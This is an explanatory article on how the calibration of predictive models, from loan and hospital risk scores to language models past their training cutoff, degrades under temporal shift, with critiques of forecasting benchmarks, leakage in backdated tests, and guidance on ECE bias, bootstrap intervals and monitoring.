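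Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compare the options on loans instead of patients. Their dataset has 1.35 million loans, of which about 20% ended in default. They trained a model on loans issued before 2010 and tested it on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. One version received no updates. A second was recalibrated each year on the previous year's loans, and a third was retrained each year on the previous three. They also tested a version that updated only when the data and its performance crossed certain thresholds, which led to one retraining and two recalibrations in nine years. These are the yearly averages:

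| Updates | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.147 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.145 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.140 |
| One retraining, two recalibrations | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.143 |

Yearly recalibration improved ECE by almost 90% as much as yearly retraining did but, as expected, did not improve AUROC. A lender who mainly needs well-calibrated probabilities could get most of the benefit from recalibration, which takes less work, but one who also wants to get better at identifying risky borrowers would have to retrain. Some of the gain from retraining may come from having more data rather than newer data, because the original model could learn only from the earliest loans.

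Rahman and Tabassum themselves draw a different conclusion. They care most about volatility, which is how much the AUROC and ECE change from year to year, and they favour the version with occasional updates because its volatility was lowest. This is an odd goal to put first, because a badly calibrated model with an ECE of 0.3 every year would have no volatility from calibration. They even prefer recalibrating twice to recalibrating once, although recalibrating once gave a lower ECE (0.026 instead of 0.032).

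The volatility estimates are also unreliable. The intervals for all four versions overlap, and the estimate for the model without updates, 0.032, lies outside its own interval of 0.033 to 0.078. This is probably because whole years were resampled at random, which puts distant years next to each other and exaggerates the jumps. The averages in the table don't have this problem, but they come from one dataset and a rough preprint.

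Both kinds of update also depend on how soon outcomes arrive. In the ten-cohort example, predictions from a model recalibrated on last year's patients are one point too high, and those from a model recalibrated on patients from three years ago are three points too high. An intensive-care unit learns within days or weeks whether a patient has died there. A lender may wait years to learn whether a loan will default, so it could not recalibrate each January on complete outcomes for the previous year's loans.

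### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Recalibration assumes that new outcomes show whether the old predictions were right. This assumption fails when people act on the predictions. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if doctors use a model to find high-risk patients and treat them effectively, some of the predicted events never happen, and nobody can observe what would have happened without treatment.

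Suppose a model correctly predicts that 1,000 patients each have a 20% risk of a stroke without treatment, and doctors give a preventive drug to anyone whose predicted risk is above 15%. The drug halves the risk, so 100 of these patients have a stroke instead of 200. An evaluator compares the predicted 20% with the observed 10% and concludes that the model overestimates risk by ten percentage points. If the model also correctly predicted a 10% risk for a second group, who received no drug, both groups would have the same stroke rate, and the model's predictions would no longer seem to distinguish between them.

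The evaluator recalibrates the model, which now gives the high-risk patients 10%. This puts them below the threshold, so the doctors stop prescribing the drug, and 200 patients have a stroke. At the next check, the model appears to underestimate risk by ten points. The original model correctly predicted the risk without the drug, which is what doctors need to know when deciding who needs it. Recalibration replaced that prediction with the risk for patients who get the drug.

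The developers could add the treatment to the model as an input, but the result can be misleading if they ignore when the treatment happened. In the endocarditis study, some patients had heart surgery in the months after diagnosis. When Karaca and colleagues coded surgery as if it were known from the first day, the hazard of death for surgical patients was 0.58 times that of the others. When they counted patients as surgical only from the date of the operation, it was 1.44 times as high, with an interval of 0.83 to 2.49. The first figure was misleadingly low because patients had to survive long enough to have surgery, and the time they survived before the operation was counted as survival with surgery. Neither figure shows whether surgery helps, since doctors don't choose patients for it at random.

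Reynard and colleagues expect T-MACS to lose accuracy partly because hospitals use it. Decisions based on the model can also affect which outcomes a hospital records. For example, a patient sent home as very low risk may have a heart attack the next week and go to a different hospital. They therefore plan to use national hospital and death records for the 30 days after each visit, so that a heart attack treated elsewhere still counts against the prediction.

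## Language models after their training data ends

The hospital models went out of date because patients and treatments changed while the formulas stayed the same, and language models go out of date similarly. A model's training data stops at a date called the training cutoff, and the model answers questions about later years from what was true before then.

Facts change after a model's training data ends. A calibration test also becomes less reliable over time, because some of its answers become outdated and its questions end up in the training data of later models. A provider may also change the model or its settings without changing its name, so the system in use is no longer the one tested. A company relying on last year's calibration result for a chatbot needs to consider separately whether the chatbot's knowledge, the test and the system are still current.

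### Comparing confidence before and after the cutoff

To measure how a model's knowledge goes out of date, an evaluator can sort questions by when their current answers became true. "Who is the prime minister?" belongs after the model's training cutoff if the current prime minister took office after it, even if the question is ten years old. The evaluator then compares accuracy and average confidence on the questions before and after the cutoff, much as with a chronological split of patients.

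Here is an invented example, in which nine in ten of the test questions have an answer from before the cutoff:

| Answer became true | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 80% | 85% | 5 points |
| After the cutoff | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| All questions pooled | 77% | 84.5% | 7.5 points |

A developer might well accept a gap of 7.5 points. But the gap would be 17.5 points for someone who asks about recent matters half the time, and 30 for someone who asks only about them. As with other shifts, lowering all confidence by the same amount can't correct the gap for both older and recent matters.

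A model's training data can't show which facts changed after the data ended, but the model can still avoid overconfidence by lowering its confidence as time passes. Suppose 30% of football coaches lose their jobs each year. After two years, 0.7² = 49% are still in place, so a model that assigned 95% confidence to a coach's name at the cutoff should assign about 47% two years later. This adjustment requires today's date and a rough estimate of how long coaches keep their jobs.

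A model may have seen data from after its stated cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers state a cutoff to warn users about unreliable answers, not to guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, but when its instructions gave the cutoff as November, it supplied the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. It could have guessed the date, since the press was already discussing a visit in October. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date, which is a strict limit as long as nobody adds newer information to the model's instructions.

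### Facts that have changed

Accuracy falls after the training cutoff. *TiEBe* (2025), a benchmark of notable world events, found roughly stable accuracy for events from 2015 to 2022 and a marked drop for 2023 to 2025, which is consistent with the models' cutoffs. Most models also refused to answer more often in the later period, so their behaviour reflected some of the uncertainty. But a refusal rate doesn't show how confident the models were in the answers they gave.

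Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, come closer to measuring that. They wrote 3,511 questions about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year, and checked the answers against dated records in Wikidata. They gave the questions to six small open-weight models with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. For example, when asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel, a former coach, instead of Luis Enrique.

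They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one token and high when it spreads it across many. Average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for stale answers and 2.93 for invented names, so stale answers looked more certain than invented names. A filter set at the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of stale answers on average, ranging from 37% for Llama 3.1 to 72% for Qwen 2.5.

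Elbadry and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores cannot detect outdated facts. This seems too strong for a user who mainly wants to know whether an answer is right. They tested whether entropy could separate facts that had changed from facts that hadn't, and it did little better than chance (AUROC 0.53). But stale answers had clearly higher entropy than correct ones. Only 31% of stale answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer, compared with the half expected if entropy did not help distinguish the two. Part of that difference may come from the year in the question, because all the stale answers concern years after the training cutoff.

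A simple classifier trained on each model's internal activations to recognise changed facts reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95. The models' training data can't include changes that happened after it ended, so the classifier presumably detects something else, such as how many rival names a question activates. This suggests that a developer could get a better warning from a model's activations than from its output.

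There is little direct evidence on how confident models are about facts that have changed. Entropy isn't a probability of being right, so these results can't show how much the gap grows. The largest model tested had only nine billion parameters.

### Calibration on forecasting questions

Forecasting questions are easier to find in large numbers, and their outcomes are dated. Forecasting is also a different task, because nobody knows the answers in advance, such as who will win next month's election. Low accuracy is therefore not a fault in a forecaster, but a good forecaster's probabilities should still match how often the predicted events happen.

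In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) introduced KalshiBench, a collection of questions from the US prediction market Kalshi. Nel tested five models on 300 questions that resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' stated training cutoffs. The models' expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, and Nel concluded that extra reasoning makes calibration worse.

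Most of these ECEs are probably far too high. The models were asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a probability below 50% only once in 300 questions. Yet it must have answered "no" often, because it was right 65.3% of the time and always answering "yes" would have been right only 40% of the time. It evidently reported confidence in its own answer instead, and the ECE compared that confidence with how often the outcome was "yes". For its answers above 90% confidence, the paper gives an "accuracy" of 34% in one place and an error rate of 28% in another, which can't both be right. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen show milder forms of the same mismatch.

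Average confidence in the chosen answer and accuracy are safer figures:

| Model | Published ECE | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 0.395 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 |

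All five models were still overconfident. The gap between average confidence and average accuracy can understate the ECE but not overstate it, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out in the averages. When the models were more than 90% confident, 15 to 32% of their answers were wrong. But GPT-5.2 no longer stands out, so the conclusion about reasoning loses most of its support. Nel also tested no questions from before the cutoff, so the results don't show whether the models would have been less overconfident on those.

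Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, did compare two periods, with 3,000 questions from another prediction market, Polymarket. Half had resolved by the end of 2024 and half after 30 June 2025. The models saw only the question and could not search. If knowledge of outcomes mattered much, the later scores should have been worse, but all six models had better Brier scores on the later questions:

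| Model | Stated cutoff | Brier score, to end of 2024 | Brier score, from 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 0.211 | 0.183 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.211 | 0.192 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | 0.220 | 0.189 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | October 2023 | 0.264 | 0.234 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | October 2023 | 0.231 | 0.210 |

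The reliability term of Opus's Brier score fell from 0.023 to 0.012, so the typical gap between probability and frequency shrank from about 15 points to 11. The intervals overlap, so the improvement may be due to chance, but Opus shows no sign of the collapse in the invented example. Resolution worsened from 0.048 to 0.034, so Opus was somewhat less able to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

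This is counter-evidence, though weaker than it looks. The later period starts before the stated cutoffs of three of the four Claude models. Only 664 of Sonnet 4.6's 1,152 later questions resolved after its cutoff. The problem is small for Opus 4.6, which had about 50 later questions that resolved before its cutoff. The later questions were also easier to score well on. Their uncertainty term was 0.018 lower, which is more than the improvement in Opus's score, and the old Qwen models improved about as much as the two Opus models.

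Many markets are obscure, and the models also seem to have remembered few of the earlier outcomes, or their scores there would have been much better than 0.2. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by trading volume. In the earlier period, all four Claude models did at least as well on the most traded questions as on the least traded ones, but in the later period they did worse on the most traded. One would expect this pattern if the models remembered some famous events. A test of well-known facts could therefore show a much larger change at the cutoff.

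### What a gap at the cutoff means

Developers also use the before-and-after comparison to detect leakage, where a model's forecasts draw on outcomes it saw in training. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison is an unreliable test. They took questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting benchmark, and kept only those that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no outcome should have been in the training data. They then split the questions in half by date. Four of five leading models still did better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 in Brier score relative to a human crowd.

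They attribute the decline to recency. A model has more useful background on events soon after its cutoff than on events a year later, so its forecasts get worse further from the cutoff even if it has memorised nothing. Scores alone can't distinguish this effect from leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that if a model's average Brier score before the cutoff is 0.2, then without some outside reference its score without leakage could be anything from 0.2 to 1.

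Two references can help detect leakage. The first is the cutoff itself. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memorised outcomes stop abruptly, so a sudden jump in error at the cutoff suggests leakage. The second is a model with an earlier cutoff, which shows how much scores change when no leakage is possible. Tests using these references found one clear sign of leakage among current models, and no significant leakage at the cutoff in five models that the simple comparison would have flagged.

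A company deciding how far to trust next month's forecasts has less need to know whether the gap comes from recency or leakage, because in either case the score on the earlier questions overstates how good those forecasts will be. But the figures are differences in Brier score, so they don't show how much of the decline comes from worse calibration and how much from worse discrimination.

### Leaked outcomes in backdated tests

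Waiting for events to happen is slow, so researchers often run backdated tests. They choose an event whose outcome they already know and ask a model to forecast it as if from an earlier date. If the outcome leaks to the model, its high confidence will look justified.

A faint leak can do a lot of damage. Suppose an honest forecast for an event is 0.4 and the event happens, which gives a Brier score of 0.6² = 0.36. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.7, the score falls to 0.3² = 0.09. In general, moving a fraction *w* of the way removes a share

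$$1-(1-w)^2 = w(2-w)$$

of the error, so half of the leak gives three quarters of the benefit. Zhang and Stadie derive this rule on the assumption that leaks always pull forecasts towards the truth.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" in a set of questions that had all resolved by January 2024. It could only have resolved that early if the answer was "yes". At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of the questions in another dataset were trivial for a forecaster who knew when the test took place.

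Search results leak far more later information, even with a date filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used Google's date filter to search for pages from before each of 393 resolved questions opened on the forecasting site Metaculus. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions with Google and 55% with DuckDuckGo. Leaks occur when websites update old articles without changing the date or show links to recent news beside old stories. For example, a 2016 article about North Korean missiles carried a link to a report of a launch in December 2023.

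To measure the effect, El Lahib and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages for 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.108 with pages that revealed the answer or gave strong hints, and 0.242 with pages free of later information. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. An evaluator who trusted the date filter would have thought the model was an excellent forecaster, when it was barely better than that baseline.

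Even a test without leaks can mislead, because outcomes depend on each other. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in 2023 that assumes one candidate will win the next US presidential election and answers every political question accordingly. Half the time, its confident answers all turn out right together, and it appears highly skilled. Three hundred questions from the same few weeks, as in KalshiBench, can therefore provide less evidence than three hundred independent ones.

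### Does search solve the problem?

When a chatbot can search the web, its training cutoff matters much less for facts that have changed. If it searches and finds a current page naming Luis Enrique, the old name in its training data does little harm.

The chatbot has to search first, though. Some systems save time by searching only when the model is uncertain, but the entropy results suggest that this would miss many stale answers. A system that always searches when a question involves facts that tend to change avoids this problem but runs more searches. Elbadry and colleagues report that using their classifier to decide when to search gives similar accuracy with fewer searches.

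No page can contain the answer to a question about a future event. In El Lahib and colleagues' experiment, leak-free pages hardly improved the model's forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.242 compared with 0.244 without any pages. This shows that search doesn't guarantee better probabilities, but a test of one model on 93 questions isn't enough to conclude that search never helps forecasters, especially as the researchers picked questions for which leaked answers existed.

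It is also unclear whether a chatbot's confidence reflects the reliability of the pages its search finds. Suppose a chatbot always repeats the top page's answer with 0.95 confidence. If that page is right for 95% of questions about heads of government and 60% of questions about coaches of small clubs, the chatbot is calibrated on the first topic and overconfident by 35 percentage points on the second. Kim and Kang found that token confidence depends heavily on the text before an answer, so an outdated page could plausibly raise confidence in an outdated answer.

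El Lahib and colleagues found slight evidence that a model's confidence can fail to match the pages it is given. When gpt-oss-120b received only pages that an automated judge had classified as revealing the answer, its median Brier score was 0.014 but its average was 0.129. An average that high means the worse half of the forecasts averaged at least 0.24, about as bad as always answering 50%. The model may have misread those pages, or the judge, which was the same model, may have misclassified them. None of these experiments measured the calibration of a chatbot with live search, which is what most users now have.

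### When the test gets old

Suppose a test uses an answer key from 2023, and 10% of the answers have since changed. A new model answers 90% of the questions correctly by current facts and gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, so it is calibrated. On the changed questions, its up-to-date answers don't match the old key, so its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and it appears overconfident by nine points. An older model that matches 90% of the 2023 key at the same confidence would appear calibrated, although only 81% of its answers are still true.

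Test questions also become familiar to newer models, which can make poor calibration look good. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested models on findings from three reports by the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel. GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data ended before the last two reports came out, while other models' data ended after all three. A difference in calibration between these models could partly reflect which reports were in their training data.

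### When the model or its settings change

A provider can also replace a model after someone has tested it. Most providers give each version its own name and don't change its weights after release, according to Paleka and colleagues, so a company can avoid most of this problem by recording the exact version. The instructions given to the model can still change. For example, the instructions in Claude's app reportedly included information about the January 2025 US presidential inauguration for a model with a November 2024 cutoff.

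Outside evaluators can't always control the settings either. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) used the provider's default temperature for Claude Sonnet 5 because the service rejected any other value. The paper limits its conclusions to the recorded versions and dates.

After a developer trains a model further, an existing method of estimating its confidence may stop tracking what the model gets right. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, using versions of three open models saved at different stages of training. They looked separately at questions that one version got right and another got wrong. A confidence score that reflects only a question's difficulty can't distinguish the two versions, because the question is the same for both.

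One experiment tested the model Marin 8B on quiz questions from *Jeopardy!* and compared two measures of confidence, the total probability the model gave to its answer and an estimator trained on the later versions of the model. Over all questions, their AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.886 for the probability and 0.890 for the estimator. On questions where the versions differed, the probability reached 0.760 and the estimator 0.825. The 0.760 isn't impressive, because on another quiz set, just giving later versions more confidence reached 0.783 on such questions. Training one estimator on several versions helped, which suggests that an estimator trained on a single version partly learns peculiarities of that version.

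Changes of settings matter too, and the exam-question result from Doula and Mühlhäuser's audit of conformal prediction was the most severe of several. They ran their eight models, of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, in 12 configurations: weights stored with 16, 8 or 4 bits, combined with temperatures of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The promised coverage was 90%. These are the averages when the model in use had 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5:

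| Dataset | Calibrated in the same configuration | Average of the 11 others | Worst of the 11 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On a fourth dataset, which tests commands for mobile phones, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. The drop in coverage also depended on the model. On DBpedia-14, with 4-bit weights and results averaged over the temperatures in use, coverage under the worst calibration choice was 89% for one model and 22% for another. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the matched tests, which all showed coverage near 90%.

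Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that a change in either temperature or quantization is enough to cause the problem. The evidence is good for temperature but weaker for quantization. In the experiment meant to isolate quantization, they held the temperature in use at 0.5, but nine of the 11 mismatched calibrations had a different temperature. The averages therefore mix the two effects. Temperature is also the more obvious candidate because it acts directly on confidence.

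They also tried to fix this by calibrating in every configuration and using the most cautious cutoff. This brought coverage back to 90% in nearly all cases but made the sets of answers larger and so less useful. It also requires knowing which configurations the provider might use, and a customer who sees only the model's name usually doesn't know that.

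## Designing an evaluation that avoids the three errors

A good test result supports a claim about one version of a model, one kind of case and one period. A clinic that wants to rely on its classifier beyond those limits has to test it there too, and decide beforehand what result would be good enough.

### Start with the decision

For the clinic's nurse, a wrong treatment is as bad as eight referrals. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, treatment costs 8(1 − *p*) referrals on average and a referral costs one. Treatment is therefore better only when

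$$p > \frac{7}{8} = 0.875$$

The clinic mainly needs to know whether the answers the nurse would act on are right at least 87.5% of the time. Reporting a confidence of 0.5 when it should be 0.6 doesn't change what the nurse does, because she would refer the patient either way.

The evaluator should still report accuracy, AUROC, ECE and the Brier score together, because any one of them can look good while another is poor. It also helps to report average confidence minus accuracy, which gives the direction of the error. (If the clinic is comparing training methods rather than choosing a classifier, it should compare models of similar accuracy.)

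### Recalibrate and test on different cases

*Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong when the same cases serve both purposes. The model predicts which children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels, have serious aneurysms in the heart's arteries. Only 2.4% of the children in the training data had one, so the researchers resampled the data until about half did. Among 699 other children from the same hospital, the model then predicted about 18 times as many aneurysms as occurred.

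The researchers corrected this by adding one constant to every child's log-odds. The ratio of observed to predicted aneurysms became 1.00, but they appear to have fitted the constant to the same 699 children. A constant fitted in the usual way always makes the predicted total equal the observed total in the data used to fit it:

$$\sum_i (y_i - p_i) = 0$$

The ratio would therefore have been 1.00 even if the correction failed on every later patient. The Brier score also fell, from 0.201 to 0.022. But 16 of the 699 children had an aneurysm, and a model that gave every child the same 2.3% risk would have scored 0.022 too.

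At a second hospital, 9.7% of the children had a serious aneurysm, about four times the rate at the first. Fitting a new constant there was sensible, but the researchers again seem to have judged it on the same patients they used to fit it.

A study that follows TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, and is assessed with PROBAST+AI, a tool for judging the risk of bias, may still not have tested its recalibration on new cases. The simplest safeguard is to divide the labelled data into three parts, for training, recalibration and testing. If there are too few cases for this, the evaluator can fit the recalibration on nine tenths of them, test it on the remaining tenth, and repeat with a different tenth until every case has been used for testing.

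### Test on several sources and a later period

One outside test is better than none, but its result may not hold at the next site. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting death from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, there were 0.65 deaths for every death the model predicted. For a new group, the 95% prediction interval for that ratio ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so the model might predict about four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many.

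A developer with data from several hospitals can estimate this variation before release by training on all but one hospital, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each hospital. Van Calster and colleagues recommend this method, along with a local test before any hospital starts using a model.

The evaluator also has to choose which groups to report separately. Age and sex are obvious choices, but equipment can matter as much. For example, a network that detected hip fractures in X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were matched on personal characteristics and details such as the scanner model, the AUROC fell to 0.52. The network had apparently learned a lot about which scanners hospitals use for injured patients, so a new scanner could change its output even if the patients stayed the same.

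The test labels may be uncertain too. Seven expert radiologists who looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays all agreed on only 52, so the measured calibration of a pneumonia classifier could depend on whose reading is used as the label.

### An invented example

Take the classifier that gives 0.99 to 800 of 1,000 answers and 0.93 to the other 200. Its developer recalibrates these values to 0.95 and 0.70 using separate photographs. The clinic has two years of its own diagnosed cases, and uses the later year as a chronological test. All the figures in this table are invented:

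| Test added | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Right at the top confidence | What the nurse should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the developer's held-out photographs | 90% | – | – | – | – | Treat everyone |
| Calibration on the same photographs | 90% | 0.72 | 0.078 | 0.092 | 95% | Wait for recalibration |
| Recalibrated, on new photographs from the same source | 90% | 0.72 | 0 | 0.080 | 95% | Treat at 0.95, refer at 0.70 |
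| The clinic's patients, year 1 | 76% | 0.67 | 0.115 | 0.177 | 85% | Refer everyone |
| Year 1, close-ups only | 89% | 0.70 | 0.010 | 0.088 | 94% | Treat close-ups at 0.95, refer the rest |
| Year 2, close-ups only | 75% | 0.61 | 0.150 | 0.200 | 80% | Refer everyone |

Going by accuracy alone, the nurse would treat everyone, because 90% is above the threshold of 87.5%. But in the calibration test, answers given with 0.93 confidence are right only 70% of the time, so the nurse would do better to refer those patients.

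The developer's good result does not hold on the clinic's own photographs. Of 700 answers given with 0.95 confidence, only 595 (85%) are right. Most of the shortfall comes from phone snapshots, where 219 of 300 answers (73%) are right, compared with 376 of 400 (94%) for close-ups. If the clinic had no later data, it could use the classifier for close-ups.

In the second year, the classifier is right on only 320 of the 400 close-ups to which it assigns 0.95 confidence. Recalibration would lower that confidence to 0.80, which would match the classifier's accuracy on them but fall below the threshold. The nurse would then have to refer everyone, so the clinic needs a retrained classifier or a different one.

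### Sampling error and bias in the ECE

Some of the differences in such a table could be due to chance. If 100 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and each really has a 90% chance of being right, the standard error of the observed share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} = 0.03$$

Anything from 84% to 96% would be unsurprising. In the invented example, the 95% interval for the 700 answers given at 0.95 confidence in year 1 runs from 82.4% to 87.6%, so it just includes the threshold. The result for close-ups in year 2 is nearly four standard errors below the threshold.

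The ECE adds up these chance gaps, and because it takes absolute values, they can't cancel between bins. A chance gap averages about 0.8 standard errors. If *N* answers with confidence near *p* fall into *B* equal bins, a perfectly calibrated model will have an ECE of about

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{B\,p(1-p)}{N}}$$

If a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with confidence near 0.9, its expected ECE from chance alone is 0.024 with ten equal-sized bins and 0.048 with 40. This matters for small benchmarks. The human volunteer in ConfidenceBench had an ECE of 0.053 on 200 questions. With ten bins of 20 answers each, a perfectly calibrated person with a similar Brier score could get about the same ECE by chance.

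Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias on realistic data. They fitted curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers, covering the distribution of confidence and the relation between confidence and accuracy. They could then simulate test sets from a model whose true calibration error they knew, and compare the estimate from each set with the true value.

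The usual estimate of calibration error was most biased when the model was perfectly calibrated. Bins with equal numbers of answers gave less biased results than bins of equal width. Image classifiers assign high confidence to most of their answers, so equal-width bins put nearly all the answers in the top bin and only a few in each of the others. Wide bins can also bias the estimate downwards.

Roelofs and colleagues choose the number of bins by starting with a few and adding more for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. They also tested an older method that estimates the bias and subtracts it, which did better than theirs when the model was perfectly calibrated. When they used the standard ECE to pick one of three recalibration methods, they picked the best one for three of the ten classifiers, compared with seven when they used their own version. These counts are approximate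 because they had to estimate which method was best from the fitted curves.

They also found that detecting a calibration error of 2% takes more than 10,000 answers, and that with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% show up reliably. These figures are for the root-mean-square gap rather than the average gap, and for one simulated pattern of error, but they are still a reason to doubt small differences in ECE on tests such as KalshiBench, which has 300 questions.

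A clinic can often use fewer answers because its question is narrower. If a classifier is 90% accurate and overconfident by two percentage points on average, a test of about 900 answers makes that gap equal to two standard errors. Overconfidence at some confidence levels can cancel out underconfidence at others in this average, so the clinic should also check the answers near its threshold.

### Intervals by resampling

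Every figure in an evaluation should have an interval. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) describes the usual method, the bootstrap. The evaluator draws many new test sets of the same size from the original one, with replacement, and calculates the metric on each. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the results. If the evaluator fitted the recalibration to the test data, they have to refit it on each new set, or the interval will leave out part of the uncertainty.

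Bootstrap intervals work less well for the ECE than for accuracy. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, found that these intervals contain the true value less often than they should, especially when the calibration error is small. The ECE of a resampled test set is almost never zero, so an interval made from such values will exclude zero even if the model is perfectly calibrated. The paper's method corrects the bias and produces intervals that can include zero.

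A developer whose interval for calibration error includes zero can correctly say that the test didn't distinguish the model from a calibrated one, but this can be a very weak claim, because a small enough test would give the same result for almost any model. The upper end of the interval is more useful because it shows how large an error the test can't rule out.

The choice of bootstrap matters too when researchers test a risk model on the data they built it from and correct for the resulting optimism. *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* (2026) found that two kinds of interval for calibration contained the true value about 95% of the time when there were many events for each input, while two narrower kinds did so much less often. For most evaluators, the easiest solution is to report an interval for average confidence minus accuracy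 and another for the share of correct answers at each confidence level. Neither measure involves absolute values, so the ordinary bootstrap works well unless there are very few cases.

### Monitoring when labels are late or missing

The clinic learns the true diagnosis of fewer patients once it uses the classifier. The dermatologist diagnoses everyone the nurse refers, but the nurse hears about the patients she treated herself mainly when they come back.

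Suppose she treats 1,000 patients for whom the classifier gives an answer with 0.95 confidence, and 950 of the answers are right. If 4% of the patients with right answers and 60% of those with wrong answers return with a complaint, the clinic has diagnoses only for those who return, 38 with right answers and 30 with wrong ones. Judged on those 68 patients, the classifier appears to be right 56% of the time, although it is perfectly calibrated.

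A random audit will solve this, though more returning patients won't. The clinic could randomly select one in 20 of the patients it would otherwise treat, whatever the classifier's confidence, and send them to the dermatologist. To estimate overall accuracy, it would count each audited patient 20 times and each ordinary referral once. It could use the audited patients alone to check whether answers given at 0.95 confidence are still right often enough.

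Late labels make an evaluation out of date. Suppose a diagnosis takes two months to arrive and the clinic collects 100 a month. A check on the latest 400 diagnoses then covers patients from two to six months ago. If accuracy is falling by one point a month and confidence stays the same, confidence now exceeds accuracy by about four points more than the check shows. The clinic should also wait until all of a month's diagnoses are in before including that month, because the ones that arrive early may be the easy cases.

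Meanwhile it can monitor the model's version and settings, missing inputs, the mix of cameras, average confidence, and the share of answers above 0.875, all without labels. A sudden change in any of these is a good reason to label some cases. For example, the thirst model in Nanjing flagged a much larger share of its later patients, a warning sign that was visible without outcome data.

The absence of such changes is much weaker evidence, because all of these figures can stay the same during a concept shift, such as a narrower definition of eczema. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a way to recalibrate a model without labels, but the method needs a second model that is already roughly calibrated. Developers usually choose that second model based on earlier experience with its model family, and that experience may no longer apply after a shift.

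### When to recalibrate

The clinic should decide beforehand which results would make it act. For example, it could stop basing treatment on the classifier's answers if the interval for the share of correct answers among those given at 0.95 confidence lies entirely below 87.5%, and recalibrate the classifier if its average confidence clearly differs from its accuracy.

Frequent checks produce false alarms. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. A stricter threshold for raising an alarm, or a second sample after each alarm, would reduce false alarms, but the clinic would take longer to notice a real change.

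Recalibration on a small sample can also make a good model worse. At 90% accuracy, the standard error of the observed accuracy is 4.2 percentage points with 50 labels, 2 points with 225 and 1 point with 900. If the classifier is overconfident by only two points, a correction based on 50 labels could easily leave it further off.

### Are 50 labels enough?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) covers models that return a decision instead of text. Roitman credits Li and Yang with showing that as few as 50 labelled examples recover most of a model's calibration after a shift, and advises developers to collect 50 to 200.

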